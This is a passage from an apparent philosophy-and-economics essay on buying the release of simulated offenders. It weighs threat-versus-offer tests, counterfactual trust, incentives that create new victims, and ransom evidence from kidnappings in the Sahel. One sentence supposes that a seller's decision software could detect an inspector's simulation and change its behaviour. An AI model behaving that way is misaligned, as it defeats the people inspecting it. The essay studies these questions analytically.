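Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the starting point for later work, prefers a moral baseline. He counts a proposal as a threat if the proposer will make the recipient worse off than the recipient *ought* to be, which often means violating the recipient's rights. The threat is coercive only if it also leaves the recipient no reasonable choice but to give in.

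This is awkward to apply to a buy-out, because the demand goes to the paying community while the offender suffers the pain. Nozick's slave receives the demand and would also suffer the pain. It is hard to see which of the paying community's own rights a foreign prison violates, so if Wertheimer's test is read strictly, none of the five cases involves a threat. The obvious repair is to ask whether the *offender* would be worse off than he ought to be. The makers' proposal then counts as a threat, since a community that designs someone to commit a crime can hardly complain that he committed it. The stretchers' proposal does too, at least for the second century of the sentence, because they used to think one century was enough.

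The other three communities hold real criminals, so the result depends on whether those criminals deserve their punishment. If they do, the opportunists pass along with the believers, because their prisoners are getting a deserved punishment even though the opportunists don't care whether it is deserved.

This is a problem for anyone who hoped to use the moral baseline as a neutral rule. Moral trade is attractive because the two communities don't have to agree about desert, but we can't use the repaired test to classify the believers until someone settles whether the offenders deserve punishment. A shared enforcer applying the test would therefore have to take sides. If it concluded that the punishment violated the offenders' rights, it would be odd for it to supervise a deal that paid the believers to stop.

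Nozick's tie-break doesn't help, because the paying community always prefers that nobody gets punished. The philosopher Michael Gorr would use the recipient's preferences in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* reports his view of the closest case in this literature to a buy-out, in which Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith proposes to change the habit for a fee. Gorr accepts that Smith's proposal is coercive, so he would presumably say the same of all five communities. The encyclopedia objects that his view makes it difficult to explain why sacking an idle worker or disconnecting a customer who won't pay isn't coercive too, since workers would like their wages without working and customers would like free electricity.

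Wertheimer's second condition is also hard to settle. The paying community could refuse and lose nothing of its own, which suggests that it has a reasonable choice. Its members might reply that no decent person could keep 600 units and leave a hundred people in agony for a year. Wertheimer thinks the answer depends on both how bad the threat is and what the threatened person is told to do. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but could still be expected to refuse to commit murder. Handing over 600 units is much closer to signing a contract, which supports the members' reply.

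### What the seller would have done anyway

Baumann suggests a default option that requires no view about desert. It is what a party would have done if it had simply been maximising its own utility, meaning pursuing whatever it values. In a trade, both parties change their behaviour in ways that leave both better off than under the default. In extortion, one party threatens to make the other worse off than under the default unless it gets resources. Carrying out the threat usually costs the threatener something too, or at least brings it no benefit. (Baumann keeps a third term, retaliation, for harm in response to somebody else's harmful or uncooperative act.)

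By this test, the believers are trading, because they want to punish. The opportunists are extorting, because without a buyer they would save electricity by not punishing anyone. The stretchers are trading when they offer to drop the first century of each sentence, but extorting when they offer to drop the second, which they would not impose without a buyer. Unfortunately, the makers are also trading, because they want more guilty people and more punishment, and they pursued this for years before anyone offered them payment.

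The converts are the hardest case because their values changed after they heard about the payments. They are as sincere as the believers if judged by their current values, but opportunists if judged by their earlier ones. Baumann's definition doesn't specify which values to use, and he calls the notion of a default option vague.

People often acquire sincere moral views under pressure, which is a problem for any test that counts only the values a community would have held if buyers had never existed. Forethought's essay on convergence gives the example of the Mormon Church, which the American government pressed hard to abandon polygamy. In 1890 the church's president reported a revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. Few people would call them insincere because of how the change began. Similarly, if a community adopts punishment to get buyers' money, and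 its members' grandchildren grow up believing that offenders deserve to be punished, it seems strange to call the grandchildren extortionists, even though the money is the reason they believe it.

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that both parties to a trade can agree it has not made the world worse, while the target of a threat may think the world is worse because the threat was made, whether or not he gives in. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat lots of them unless he gives her resources. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved.

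This contains two comparisons, which give different answers for the believers. The paying community is glad that the believers made the proposal, since otherwise the punishment would continue, but it isn't glad that they exist. If the test is whether Alice's absence would be an improvement, every community with objectionable habits becomes an extortionist as soon as it agrees to stop one of them for payment. Comparing outcomes with and without the proposal seems a better way to identify threats. It gives roughly the same results as Baumann's test and has the same trouble with the converts.

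The narrower comparison also helps in judging a contract's terms. A term that lets the believers resume the original punishment when payments stop leaves the buyer no worse off than with no contract, but a term that lets them double the punishment adds a threat to the trade.

### Making the buyer responsible

In *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, the philosopher Stephen White (2017) asks what is wrong with coercing people, and he deliberately avoids relying on the line between threats and offers. In his example, a boss may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't hand in his reports, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose the tyres than the job. The difference seems to be that she has a right to fire him but no right to damage his car. It can't be how much pressure he is under, because the threat to his job could put him under more.

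White's explanation is that a wrongful threat shifts responsibility. A mugger is responsible for making sure that she doesn't shoot people. When she demands a wallet at gunpoint, she shifts that responsibility to her victim, who shouldn't have to bear it. She therefore wrongs him even if he hands over the wallet and she never fires.

This suits a buy-out better than Wertheimer's test because it covers threats against third parties. In one of White's cases, Gray gets Black to do something by threatening to harm Blue, which wrongs Black as well as putting Blue at risk. Black has much the same complaint even if Gray is bluffing. By the same reasoning, opportunists who are simulating no one and don't intend to start would still wrong the paying community by demanding money.

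White's main argument covers threats to do something impermissible, so whether it applies to the believers depends on whether the simulated offenders deserve punishment. He also argues that it can be wrong to threaten an act that would otherwise be permissible. Suppose Red knows that Gold is having an affair and would be justified in telling her spouse. He still does wrong if he demands money for his silence, because he lets Gold's willingness to pay decide whether he tells, when he should weigh the damage against the reasons for telling. This objection doesn't apply if he says he will tell her spouse unless she confesses.

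White doesn't discuss the sale of punishment, but the argument seems to extend to it fairly naturally. The opportunists do wrong even if their prisoners deserve the punishment, because they are no longer considering whether anyone deserves it, only who will pay. Believers who take the money and spend it on holidays are similar to Red. Believers who would release an offender only in return for help for crime victims are more like Red when he asks for a confession, since they are still weighing one moral reason against another.

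White is also concerned with threats that someone makes to influence somebody else. If the believers never approached anyone and only listened when the paying community called, they haven't made a threat. This seems to count only slightly in their favour, because an opportunist can punish people conspicuously and wait for the buyer to call.

The table compares the results. Its moral-course column uses the repaired version of Wertheimer's test, and the buyer's view is the narrower comparison.

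| Community | Normal course | Moral course | Seller's own aims | Buyer's view of the proposal | Shifted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | Offer | Offer if offenders deserve it | Offer | Offer | Wrong if undeserved, or if cash decides |
| Stretchers (added century) | Threat at first | Threat | Threat | Threat | Wrong |
| Makers | Offer | Threat | Offer | Offer | Wrong |
| Opportunists | Threat at first | Offer if offenders deserve it | Threat | Threat | Wrong |
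| Converts | Threat at first | Offer if offenders deserve it | Offer, by their new values | Unclear | Same as believers |

The makers are arguably doing the worst thing on the list, but three of the five tests classify them as honest traders. Those three tests are about whether the seller is manipulating the *buyer*, and the makers aren't. Baumann's test is probably the most useful of the five for the buyer's immediate purpose of not paying people who would have stopped anyway, but it depends on a fact the buyer can't observe.

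### Counterfactual trust

The buyer has to rely on what Ord calls counterfactual trust, which here is the belief that the punishment would have continued without the deal. Jeff Kaufman, in the blog post *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), observes that such trust rarely matters in regular trade, and that when it does, the case is nearly always extortion.

Kaufman's example is a pair of neighbours who live by the ocean. One is considering a second storey that would block the other's view, and offers not to build it in exchange for a payment. He may really want the extra rooms, and if he wants them less than his neighbour wants the view, a payment makes both of them better off. Or he may have thought of the second storey because he noticed how much his neighbour likes the sea. Kaufman calls the deal extortion either way. He thinks people prohibit such deals, including the ones that would benefit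 both sides, because the neighbour has no good way to tell whether the plan is sincere, and a market in such promises would encourage people to make plans just to be paid to drop them.

On Baumann's definitions, the neighbour with a real plan to build is trading. Kaufman makes the more practical point that if nobody can tell this neighbour from one with no real plan, a rule has to treat them alike, and the honest neighbour loses a sale because of what others might do. The believers are in the honest neighbour's position, since they may be telling the truth but have no way to prove it.

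Sellers may not even know what they would have done without the deal. Ord notes that Paul, who gives up meat as part of a deal, might be fairly sure that he wasn't about to become a vegetarian this year, but can't say much about later years. Contract law can't help, since no court can enforce a promise about what would have happened. Ord thinks counterfactual trust works best over short periods, such as a year, and between friends or people of known character, but the two communities are unlikely to be friends.

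Suppose the believers have a 3 percent chance each year of giving up punishment for reasons of their own. A fifty-year contract would then prevent only about 25 years of punishment on average, because they would already have stopped in the remaining years. At 6 units a year, the paying community would spend almost 12 for each year of punishment prevented, which is more than the 10 it is willing to pay. With a one-year contract, it would spend about 6.2. But annual contracts also let the seller reconsider its sentences every year with the renewal in mind, which is how the believers became the stretchers.

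### Evidence about the default, and how to fake it

The most obvious evidence is a record of punishment from before there were any buyers. The believers have three centuries of it. But an opportunist could forge old files, and the prisoners' testimony would be weak evidence. At a million times normal speed, a simulated offender can live through three hundred years of punishment in under three hours, and would then honestly report having been there for centuries. Dated records held by others, such as visitors' accounts or copies lodged with the shared enforcer, would be much harder to fake. Even these can't rule out an opportunist who anticipated the buyers and started punishing early.

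Buyers could also look for costs that a community bore without hope of payment. A community seems sincere if it punishes in secret, or goes on punishing after every buyer has publicly sworn never to pay. But an opportunist may punish at a loss because it hopes to be paid later. At 1 unit per offender per year, ten years of punishing costs it 10 units per offender. If this earns it a reputation for sincerity, it recovers the money in two years of sales at 6 units per offender per year. The paying community could leave the market for a decade and see who stops, but opportunists who expect it to return will keep punishing. The test also leaves offenders to be punished for ten years, which a suffering-averse community would be reluctant to allow.

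The most direct method would be to inspect how a community makes its decisions. For a human government, this means examining minutes, private letters and votes, all of which a careful opportunist can tailor to mislead the inspector. If software makes the decisions, an inspector could in principle rerun it in a simulated world without buyers and see whether it still orders the punishment. That would be close to observing the default option itself. But the seller might hand over a decoy program, or one that detects the simulation and changes its behavior. Opportunists could also appoint a court of sincere retributivists and give it full control of sentencing. The court would deliberate without any thought of money, and only the decision to appoint it would reveal the opportunists' motive.

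The converts would pass that inspection without faking anything. To catch them, the inspector would have to rerun their history from before they heard about buyers, and small accidents during the rerun might well change the result.

Comparisons with other communities are easier to make. If similar communities that have never met a buyer punish just as harshly, the seller's story becomes more believable, though the seller will suggest the harshest ones for comparison. Evidence about communities of that type is also of little help in judging whether this one was about to stop.

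Even if perfect evidence showed that the believers would punish their prisoners when no one was offering to pay them to stop, they might still have no right to do it. Nozick's slave owner beat his slave every morning before he had anything to gain by stopping, and an inspector who reran his life without a buyer would find him still beating the slave. On Baumann's test, an abolitionist who pays him to stop is trading with him rather than being extorted, but the owner still has no right to beat the slave. If retributivism is false, the believers have no right to punish their prisoners either, and they wrong them every day that they do it, however honestly they deal with the people who pay them to stop.

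## How payments can create more victims

Suppose the paying community decides the believers are honest and buys a year of relief for their 100 prisoners at the base example's price of 6, for a gain of 400. Other communities now know how much it will pay, and some have spare computers they could use to simulate prisoners and demand payment for their release.

### Making victims to order

An opportunist can respond by creating new victims. For 1 unit, it can copy a mind, give the copy a criminal record and start punishing it. If the paying community has a standing offer of 6 units for a year's release, the opportunist makes a profit of 5 on each victim. The paying community gets nothing for its 6, because without the offer there would have been nobody to release. Its gain of 400 covers 66 of these payments, and the 67th leaves it worse off than if it had never paid for any releases.

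This optimistically assumes that the invented victims don't suffer before the sale. The opportunist probably has to run them for a while to convince the buyer that there is someone to save. If each victim suffers for one subjective year, the paying community loses 10 for the suffering and 6 for the release, so 25 victims use up the 400. At a million times normal speed, that year takes about 32 seconds, and a demonstration for an inspector could easily last longer than that.

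Kelly's *Strategic Spillovers* examines people who cause harm on purpose so that others will pay them to stop. His examples run from a "livery stable scam" in nineteenth-century Chicago to "pollution entrepreneurs" in twenty-first-century China. He calls the problem perennial, though it has received little systematic study.

Sometimes an opportunist can get paid just by threatening to create victims. *Moral Market Design* (Krauss, 2019) describes a man who in 2005 put photographs of his rabbit, Toby, on a website and threatened to kill and eat him unless people sent $50,000. Extortion laws protect people from threats against their own property, but Toby belonged to the man making the threat. An opportunist's simulated victims would likewise be on its own machines.

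A threat that works earns the opportunist the full 6, because making it costs nothing. But buyers will stop believing threats that nobody carries out. Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that following through makes an extortionist's later threats more credible, while backing down makes them less so. In the example, carrying out a threat costs the opportunist 1 and the paying community 10. An opportunist that carried out every refused threat would still make money if buyers paid more than one demand in seven, because one payment of 6 covers the cost of carrying out six threats. If the community paid exactly one demand in seven, every seven threats would cost it 66 (6 for the one it pays and 60 for the six it refuses), and about 42 threats would wipe out its gain.

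### Harsher sentences and convenient beliefs

A community with real offenders can raise its price by treating them worse. Krauss has a similar worry about his proposed market, in which people pay others to give up legal behaviour that the buyers think immoral, such as eating meat. A meat-eater might threaten to buy hundreds of pounds of meat and throw it away unless a vegetarian pays well above the market price.

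Suppose the believers make each year of punishment twice as painful, so that preventing one is worth 20 to the paying community instead of 10. If the two sides still split the gains evenly, the price rises from 6 to 11, halfway between 2 and 20. The paying community then spends 11 to prevent a year of punishment, when preventing one was worth only 10 to it before payments were proposed. If negotiations fail, a hundred people suffer twice as much as before. Sincere retributivists ought to object that the new sentences are disproportionate, but they could persuade themselves that the old ones were too lenient. A cap on the price would remove the reward for harsher sentences, though it would not limit the number of victims.

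Krauss is not very worried about this kind of extortion. Courts sometimes forbid "spite fences", which people build to annoy a neighbour or to get paid for taking them down, and he thinks the law could treat other abuses the same way. But those rulings depend on why the owner built the fence. Applying a similar rule to punishment would require finding out whether a community really believes in the punishment, the same problem that made the default option so hard to establish. The shared enforcer, as described so far, also has no authority over how communities treat their own wrongdoers.

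Communities could also fake a belief in punishment, much as the neighbour in *Counterfactual Trust* might fake plans for a second storey, or they could acquire the belief, as the converts did. The paying community should prefer a faker to a convert. With 100 offenders, it loses 600 a year to a faker while the payments last, but 1,000 a year to a convert once they end, because the convert continues the punishment.

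Krauss would let people sell only behaviour towards which they are morally indifferent, because he doesn't want anyone to be bribed out of doing what they think is right. Applied to punishment, this rule would awkwardly allow payments to opportunists who don't care about punishing, while excluding people who think they ought to punish. The paying community could instead buy only from sincere retributivists, but that would give everyone else a reason to become retributivists or pretend to be.

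### Why a subsidy can increase pollution

Even if nobody lies, payments can attract new sellers. Economists have studied the same problem in pollution control. A government that wants less sulphur in the air can charge factories ten cents for each pound they emit, or pay them ten cents for each pound they cut. *Environmental Economics* (Cropper and Oates, 1992) explains that either policy gives an existing factory the same reason to cut another pound. But the charge lowers profits and the payment raises them, so the payment draws new firms into the industry.

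William Baumol and Wallace Oates were the first to see that although a subsidy tends to reduce each firm's emissions, "it is apt to increase the emissions of the industry". Kohn's *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions* explains the simplest case, in which every unit of output causes the same amount of pollution and firms have no way to clean it up.

1. Before the subsidy, firms just break even.
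2. The subsidy pays them to pollute less, so each firm makes less of its product and collects the money.
3. Firms are now profitable, so new ones open.
4. The new firms push down the price of the product until the extra profit is gone.
5. At the lower price, customers buy more of it in total.

Each factory pollutes less than before, but total pollution can still rise because there are more factories. The economist Stuart Mestelman simulated cases in which the total rose and others in which it fell. It can fall if firms pollute less per unit of output as they shrink, or if new firms have to compete for scarce managers, which makes opening one more expensive. Kohn adds that cleaner technology could also reduce the total.

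Something similar could happen with punishment. Suppose a community has convicted 100 offenders. It values punishing the worst 20 at 8 units each and the other 80 at 1 each, for a total of 240. The courts and hardware would cost 300, so the community punishes nobody. Then the paying community offers 6 per release. The first community can now release the other 80 for 480, punish the worst 20, and come out 340 ahead.

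Ten older communities have the same values but cheaper courts, and were already punishing 100 offenders each. They also sell 80 releases and keep 20 prisoners each, so the number of people they punish falls from 1,000 to 200. The paying community would probably call this a triumph, but the total rises above 1,000 if more than 40 new communities start punishing 20 people each. The newcomers all sincerely think that their worst offenders deserve to suffer, but couldn't afford to punish them before.

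One remedy for the pollution problem, which Cropper and Oates credit to Gene Mumy, charges firms for emissions above a set level and pays them a subsidy for keeping emissions below it. Only existing firms can collect the subsidy, and they can keep collecting it even if they leave the industry. Similarly, the community paying to stop punishment could refuse to pay for anyone whose sentence began after a certain date, and keep paying communities that close their prisons for good. It would need reliable records of who was punishing whom on that date, and communities that anticipated the date would hurry to fill their prisons.

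In Kohn's example, new firms eventually stop opening because customers want only so much of the product. An opportunist who invents victims has only one customer, but that customer has promised to pay 6 for each victim until its money runs out.

### Hostages that can be copied

A kidnapper has to find someone whom other people will pay for, catch them, hide them and keep them alive. This work limits how many people he can hold, and he can sell each hostage's freedom only once, unless he catches them again. An opportunist with one simulated victim can make a thousand by copying a file. The main limit is hardware. If enough opportunists want chips and electricity, the cost of a victim will rise from 1 towards 6. At 6 the trade is no longer profitable, but by then there could be a very large number of victims.

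Copying also lets a seller sell the same release repeatedly. The seller can give the offender's file to one paying community, keep a duplicate, and offer that to another community the following week. Ten buyers who don't share information could each pay 6 for what they believe is the only copy. If they do share information, the seller can give each copy a different name and run it separately for a few days so that the files no longer match. The buyers can't dismiss the duplicates as fakes, because every copy that runs is a separate mind that suffers.

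A short story written as a thought experiment takes this to an extreme. General Thud's assistant, Fred, tells him that 2,376 aliens have landed. They are black spheres two inches across, so flimsy that one crumbles to sand in the general's hand. But the aliens have intercepted the brain scans of some people who uploaded themselves to the internet. They have made a trillion copies and will torture them until humanity marches its citizens into death camps. Fred thinks humanity should surrender, because there are only ten billion humans and the torture is much worse than death. Thud rejects the advice and fires him.

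Fred's reasoning depends on the copies outnumbering living humans a hundred to one, a ratio the aliens chose. If humanity had been a hundred times larger, the aliens could have kept that ratio by making a hundred times as many copies. Anyone who decides by comparing the total suffering on each side will therefore give in to whoever can make enough copies.

Fred later has nightmares about the copies and sees an analyst, who points out that Thud doesn't have this problem because he doesn't care about simulated people. The analyst gives Fred a procedure for changing his preferences. Some readers of the story took up this idea and pointed out that any preference is risky if others can easily frustrate it. For example, if somebody hated heaps with a non-prime number of pebbles, the aliens could build huge numbers of them and send him pictures.

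Others replied that ceasing to care wouldn't stop the threats, because the aliens couldn't be sure that Fred had changed and would lose nothing by trying. Fred's conclusion also depends on two assumptions, that simulated people matter and that one should give in to extortion, and he could reject the second while keeping the first. That seems the better choice for the paying community too, but it still leaves the copies being tortured. Whether refusing would help depends on whether the aliens would still have made the threat if they had expected Thud's answer. It is also unclear why they would stop the torture once everyone who might object was dead.

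The moral question would be much the same if the aliens had physically kidnapped 90 percent of humanity and demanded that the other 10 percent kill themselves, so one reader argued that the story isn't really about simulation. But 2,376 fragile spheres could not have kidnapped nine billion people, whereas they needed little more than a radio telescope and some sunlight to take a trillion simulated hostages.

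### Would buyers simply stop?

Ord anticipated part of this problem. He writes that somebody who thinks animals don't matter morally might start eating meat, hoping that others will pay him to stop. He compares this to insurance, which makes people more careless because someone else will pay for the damage. Ord accepts that such incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas. But he sees little danger that they would make it harmful overall, because people who strongly believed that their offers made things worse "would simply stop making such offers".

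This is roughly right for a single buyer with good information. Suppose one community does all the buying. Each genuine release it buys leads opportunists to demand payment for one invented victim. The community gains 4 on the release and loses 6 on the demand, so after 100 releases it is 200 worse off. Because it bears the whole loss, it has a strong reason to stop.

Even this buyer might take a long time to notice. If it can't tell the invented victims from the real ones, it will record 200 people rescued at a low price. Stopping the payments also won't undo all the damage, because any converts will go on punishing.

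Good information may not be enough when there are several buyers. Suppose each of ten communities has ties to ten of the 100 offenders, perhaps because they are former citizens. Each community can buy the ten releases it wants and gain 40. Its purchases lead opportunists to make ten new demands, spread evenly across the ten communities, so the buyer pays for only one, at a cost of 6. The table shows the results for one community.

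| | The other nine don't buy | The other nine buy |
|---|---|---|
| This community buys | +34 | −20 |
| This community doesn't buy | 0 | −54 |

Whatever the others do, a community is 34 better off if it buys. So all ten buy, and each ends up 20 worse off than if none of them had. (The table assumes that they pay every demand. If a community refused and the opportunist carried out the threat, the community would lose 10 instead of 6.) All ten could understand the table and strongly believe that their offers were making things worse, as Ord's reply requires, and still not stop. A community that stopped alone would abandon the ten people it cared about most, and would still receive nine demands instead of ten.

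The result depends on whom the opportunists approach. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann writes that giving in encourages others to extort the person who gave in. If opportunists approached only communities known to have paid, each buyer would receive all ten demands its purchases caused. It would lose 60 to gain 40, so it would stop buying, as Ord expects. Ord's reply fails when opportunists know that somebody is paying but don't know who. Secret payments, which might appeal to a seller worried about its reputation, therefore make things worse for the other buyers.

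Baumann also considers a "threat auction", in which several extortionists threaten the same target and each tries to make a worse threat than the others. The target can't pay them all, so some threats are more likely to be carried out. He tentatively thinks such auctions wouldn't work very well, because a target who faces endless demands has more reason to refuse all of them. But extortionists might carry out quite a few threats before they learned this.

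### When everyone waits for someone else to pay

The ten communities in the table buy too much because each cares mainly about its own ten offenders. If they cared equally about all the offenders, they might buy too little.

Suppose each of the ten communities would give up 1 unit to prevent a year of anyone's punishment. Together they value preventing that year at 10, as the single paying community did in the base example. At a price of 6, each could contribute 0.6 and gain 0.4. But all ten benefit from a release no matter who pays, so a community that contributes nothing while the other nine cover the cost gains the full 1. No community would pay 6 by itself for something worth 1 to it. Unless they find a way to share the cost, the offenders stay in prison, even if the seller is honest and no opportunists are involved.

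Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. It gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, or with something that everyone values, such as happy civilisations. They value their own simulations a thousand times as much. Without an agreement, they will all simulate themselves. If they all agree to switch, each gets a million times as much of something a thousandth as valuable to them, and is a thousand times better off. But each would prefer to keep simulating themselves while the other 999,999 switch.

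They could sign an assurance contract, under which each person pays only if enough others do. If the contract requires everyone to sign, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If it requires only 90 percent, people will sign only if they think their own signature is likely enough to be decisive. Forethought modelled such contracts for populations of thousands to tens of millions and found that they usually fail unless the gains from cooperation are extremely large. Ten communities that know each other might do better.

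People can also avoid paying by changing their own values. If they expect someone to organise a contract, they can make themselves stop caring beforehand about the good it would pay for. The organiser then leaves them out, since they would refuse to sign, and the others pay. If everybody does this, nobody pays. A paying community could save money this way by ceasing to mind the punishment, much as the converts made money by coming to believe in it.

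A shared fund would solve the free-riding problem if the communities could set one up. It would also act as the single buyer in Ord's reply, which bears the full cost of the demands it attracts and so has a reason to stop paying. But it would be a larger target. Forethought warns that coordination may make it easier to threaten a whole group with something all its members dislike. It doesn't expect such groups to end up worse off on balance by their own standards. It is less confident about people who care mostly about preventing bad outcomes, as many in a suffering-averse community do, because they bear the risk of threats without getting as much of the benefit.

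Retributivists could also set up a fund. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers as something people might unfortunately coordinate to pay for. If ten retributivist communities each value a year of deserved punishment at 2, together they could pay the seller up to 20 to continue, twice what the ten paying communities would give to prevent it.

Free-riding does at least make extortion harder. Baumann points out that many people with the same values are difficult to extort at once, because each hopes the others will pay, and anyone who pays may still see the threat carried out because someone else refused. But resisting extortion also benefits the whole group, so people will be tempted to leave that to others. In the table, a community that stops buying gives up 34 and saves the other nine a total of 54, so each of the ten would prefer that another stop first.

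## Evidence from ransoms and other payments to stop harm

These examples assume that payments attract opportunists. Kidnappers, slave traders and chemical plant operators have taken real payments to end a harm, and researchers have tried to work out whether the payments led to more of it. They couldn't run experiments, because ransoms aren't paid at random, so they had to estimate what would have happened without the payments. The paying community would have to make the same kind of estimate.

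### Ransoms and later kidnappings

The most direct estimate for kidnapping comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They took politically motivated kidnappings from 1978 to 2013, grouped countries into three sets by how often they made concessions, and fitted what statisticians call a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model. It treats kidnappings as a count of fairly rare events with some average rate. The rate can jump at certain dates, so a new war is less likely to look like the effect of an old ransom. ("Bayesian" means roughly that the method produces a range of plausible values and not a single best guess.)

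They found that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the set of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more over the whole period. Killing terrorists generally didn't reduce kidnappings, a result they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups.

Horner (2016), in the university press release *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, reports that countries that negotiated faced up to 87 percent more kidnappings than those that did not pay. This figure is hard to interpret because Todd Sandler, the study's senior author, says in the same release that every hostage a country gets back by giving in leads to approximately one more being taken, so "you're essentially trading one for one".

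Sandler's version is easier to apply to a buy-out. In the base example, the paying community gains 4 from each genuine release and loses 6 on each extra demand that the release attracts, so it breaks even at two thirds of an extra demand per release. The table shows the study's percentages as extra kidnappings per concession, which is only one possible reading.

| Source of the figure | Extra demands per release | Buyer's net result per release |
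|---|---|---|
| 1978–2013, low | 0.26 | +2.44 |
| 1978–2013, high | 0.57 | +0.58 |
| 2001–2013, low | 0.64 | +0.16 |
| 2001–2013, high | 0.87 | −1.22 |
| Sandler's "one for one" | 1.00 | −2.00 |

So the same study could support paying or refusing to pay, depending on which of the years it covers are more like the future. But Sandler has no doubt that governments should stop making concessions.

Concessions and kidnappings could also rise together without one causing the other. A group that gains territory can take more hostages and hold them longer, and holding them longer probably gets it better terms. Researchers also need to know which governments pay, but governments lie about it. CFR's *Kidnapping Ransoms and Sahel* summarises reporting by the New York Times, which put French payments since 2008 at $58.1 million, Swiss payments at $12.4 million, Spanish payments at $11 million and Austrian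 payments at $3.2 million. The four governments officially denied paying, and some of the money appeared in national budgets as development assistance.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), which uses a database of 1,185 Westerners taken hostage since 2001, finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens that kidnappers take. The United States, which refuses to pay, had the most citizens taken, at 225, compared with 148 for Italy, 143 for France and 137 for Britain. New America thinks instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen explains kidnappings better than the victims' nationality does.

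Those are totals, and there are many more Americans than Italians. Dividing by population gives roughly 2.4 hostages per million Italians, 2.1 per million French, 2.1 per million British and 0.7 per million Americans. The American figure fits the theory that refusing to pay protects people. The British one doesn't, because Britain also refuses and its citizens were about as likely to become hostages as the French, whose government paid. (Population is a crude measure, since what matters is how many people from each country go to dangerous places.)

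Comparisons between countries also underestimate the total effect of paying whenever the payments harm countries that refuse to pay. If kidnappers seize any European they can find and learn their nationality only later, French payments put British travellers at risk as well. The harm then shows up in the British figures too, and France looks no worse than Britain. The ten paying communities whose opportunists knew that somebody was paying, but not who, were in the same situation.

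Payment's effect on the hostage is much clearer. Jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, compared with 33 percent of British hostages and 25 percent of American ones. Some of that gap may reflect how much these groups hate the United States, but payment probably made a difference too. A paying community that cares about the current victims would find this evidence hard to ignore.

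Most kidnappers, like the opportunists, have no moral view about whether their victims deserve to suffer. The ransom studies are therefore very weak evidence of how the believers, who punished people for three centuries before any buyer appeared, would react to an offer.

### A record ransom in Mali

In September 2025 fighters from JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel (the dry belt south of the Sahara), seized a 78-year-old member of Dubai's ruling family from his farm near Bamako, Mali. Somebody paid for his release in late October. allAfrica's *Mali Faces Record Number of Kidnappings of Foreigners By Jihadist Group* puts the ransom for him and two business partners at almost €50 million, and quotes a Malian security source who said JNIM also got back about 30 prisoners. ADF's *JNIM Targets Wealthy Foreigners for Ransoms* (2025) puts the payment at more than $20 million but notes earlier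 reports of more than $50 million. A United Nations report in August 2026 gave a figure of approximately $50 million without naming the payer. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), three regional sources said the United Arab Emirates paid, and a UAE spokesman did not address the specifics.

A wave of kidnappings of foreigners was already under way in Mali before the ransom. The monitoring group ACLED counted at least 22 foreigners taken there between May and October, almost double the previous record of 13 in 2022. Early in November, kidnappers took five Indians and an Egyptian. A commentary, allAfrica's *Sahel*, suggests that the ransom "may have been the catalyst" for the seizure of the Indians eight days later. ACLED's year-end review, *Economic warfare escalates as militants expand beyond the Sahel* (2025), also gives 22 for Mali, but from January to 28 November, plus 8 for Niger. The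 two counts don't fit together very well, since the November victims should have made the later one higher. Even if all six of them are among the 22, most of the other 16 were already hostages when the ransom arrived.

The hope of a ransom can cause kidnappings before the ransom is paid, and JNIM had good reason to hope for one. Insight Monitor's *JNIM's $50 Million Windfall* reports that the group received around $40 million in 2020 for one French and two Italian hostages. If that payment attracted more kidnapping, the effect was slow. ACLED's *Is the Islamic State Sahel Province kidnapping more foreigners?* (2025) puts the normal rate at two to four abductions of foreigners a year in the central Sahel, except in 2022, when JNIM supposedly needed money for a war with its local rival, the Islamic State.

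JNIM also has reasons to take hostages besides ransoms. It wants to overthrow Mali's military government by ruining the economy, and in June 2025 it threatened any foreign business that operated in the country without its permission. Kidnapping engineers from a cement works scares off investors whether or not anyone pays a ransom. ISS Africa's *Sahel kidnappings* argues that money is no longer the main motive for kidnappings. They jump when JNIM first enters an area, because it wants to intimidate people, gather information and remove anyone who might resist. On Baumann's test, JNIM would be trading when it sells the freedom of a hostage it took for such reasons, since it would have taken him even if it expected no ransom.

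There is better evidence about where the money went. The UN report says that most of it went to JNIM's fighting units and that it "played a key role in financing the group's offensive across Mali", while some reached al-Qaeda's core leadership and its branch in Yemen. In April 2026 JNIM and its allies attacked the capital and killed the defence minister. The report doesn't explain how its writers traced the money, and JNIM might have attacked even with less money. Still, a ransom that changes nobody's incentives can do harm by funding violence that a group already wanted to commit. A buy-out could do the same if the seller spends the money on more punishment.

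Other changes in the Sahel look more like a market. Early in 2025 the local Islamic State branch began paying other armed groups to do its kidnapping, and ACLED thinks bandits may be seizing foreigners because they know they can sell them on. These middlemen resemble the new firms that a pollution subsidy attracts. Kidnappings of local people fell from 526 in 2021 to 222 in 2024, just before the rise in kidnappings of foreigners, who fetch much higher ransoms. ADF's *Report Shows Evolving Trend in Sahelian Kidnappings* (2026) describes an earlier shift in the other direction, citing work by Alexander Laskaris and Olivier Walther of the University of Florida that used data on nearly 58,000 violent events in 17 West African countries. Until the end of the 2010s most ransom victims were Westerners, and militants turned to local civilians as the foreigners left.

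Kidnappers who weigh the ransom they expect for a victim against the difficulty of catching him would behave roughly this way. So might an army that is gradually conquering the countryside and has less need to frighten villages it already controls.

### Buying people out of slavery in Sudan

A ransom goes to the person causing the harm, but someone who buys slaves to free them often pays a trader who can sell to other customers. Competing with those customers pushes up the price.

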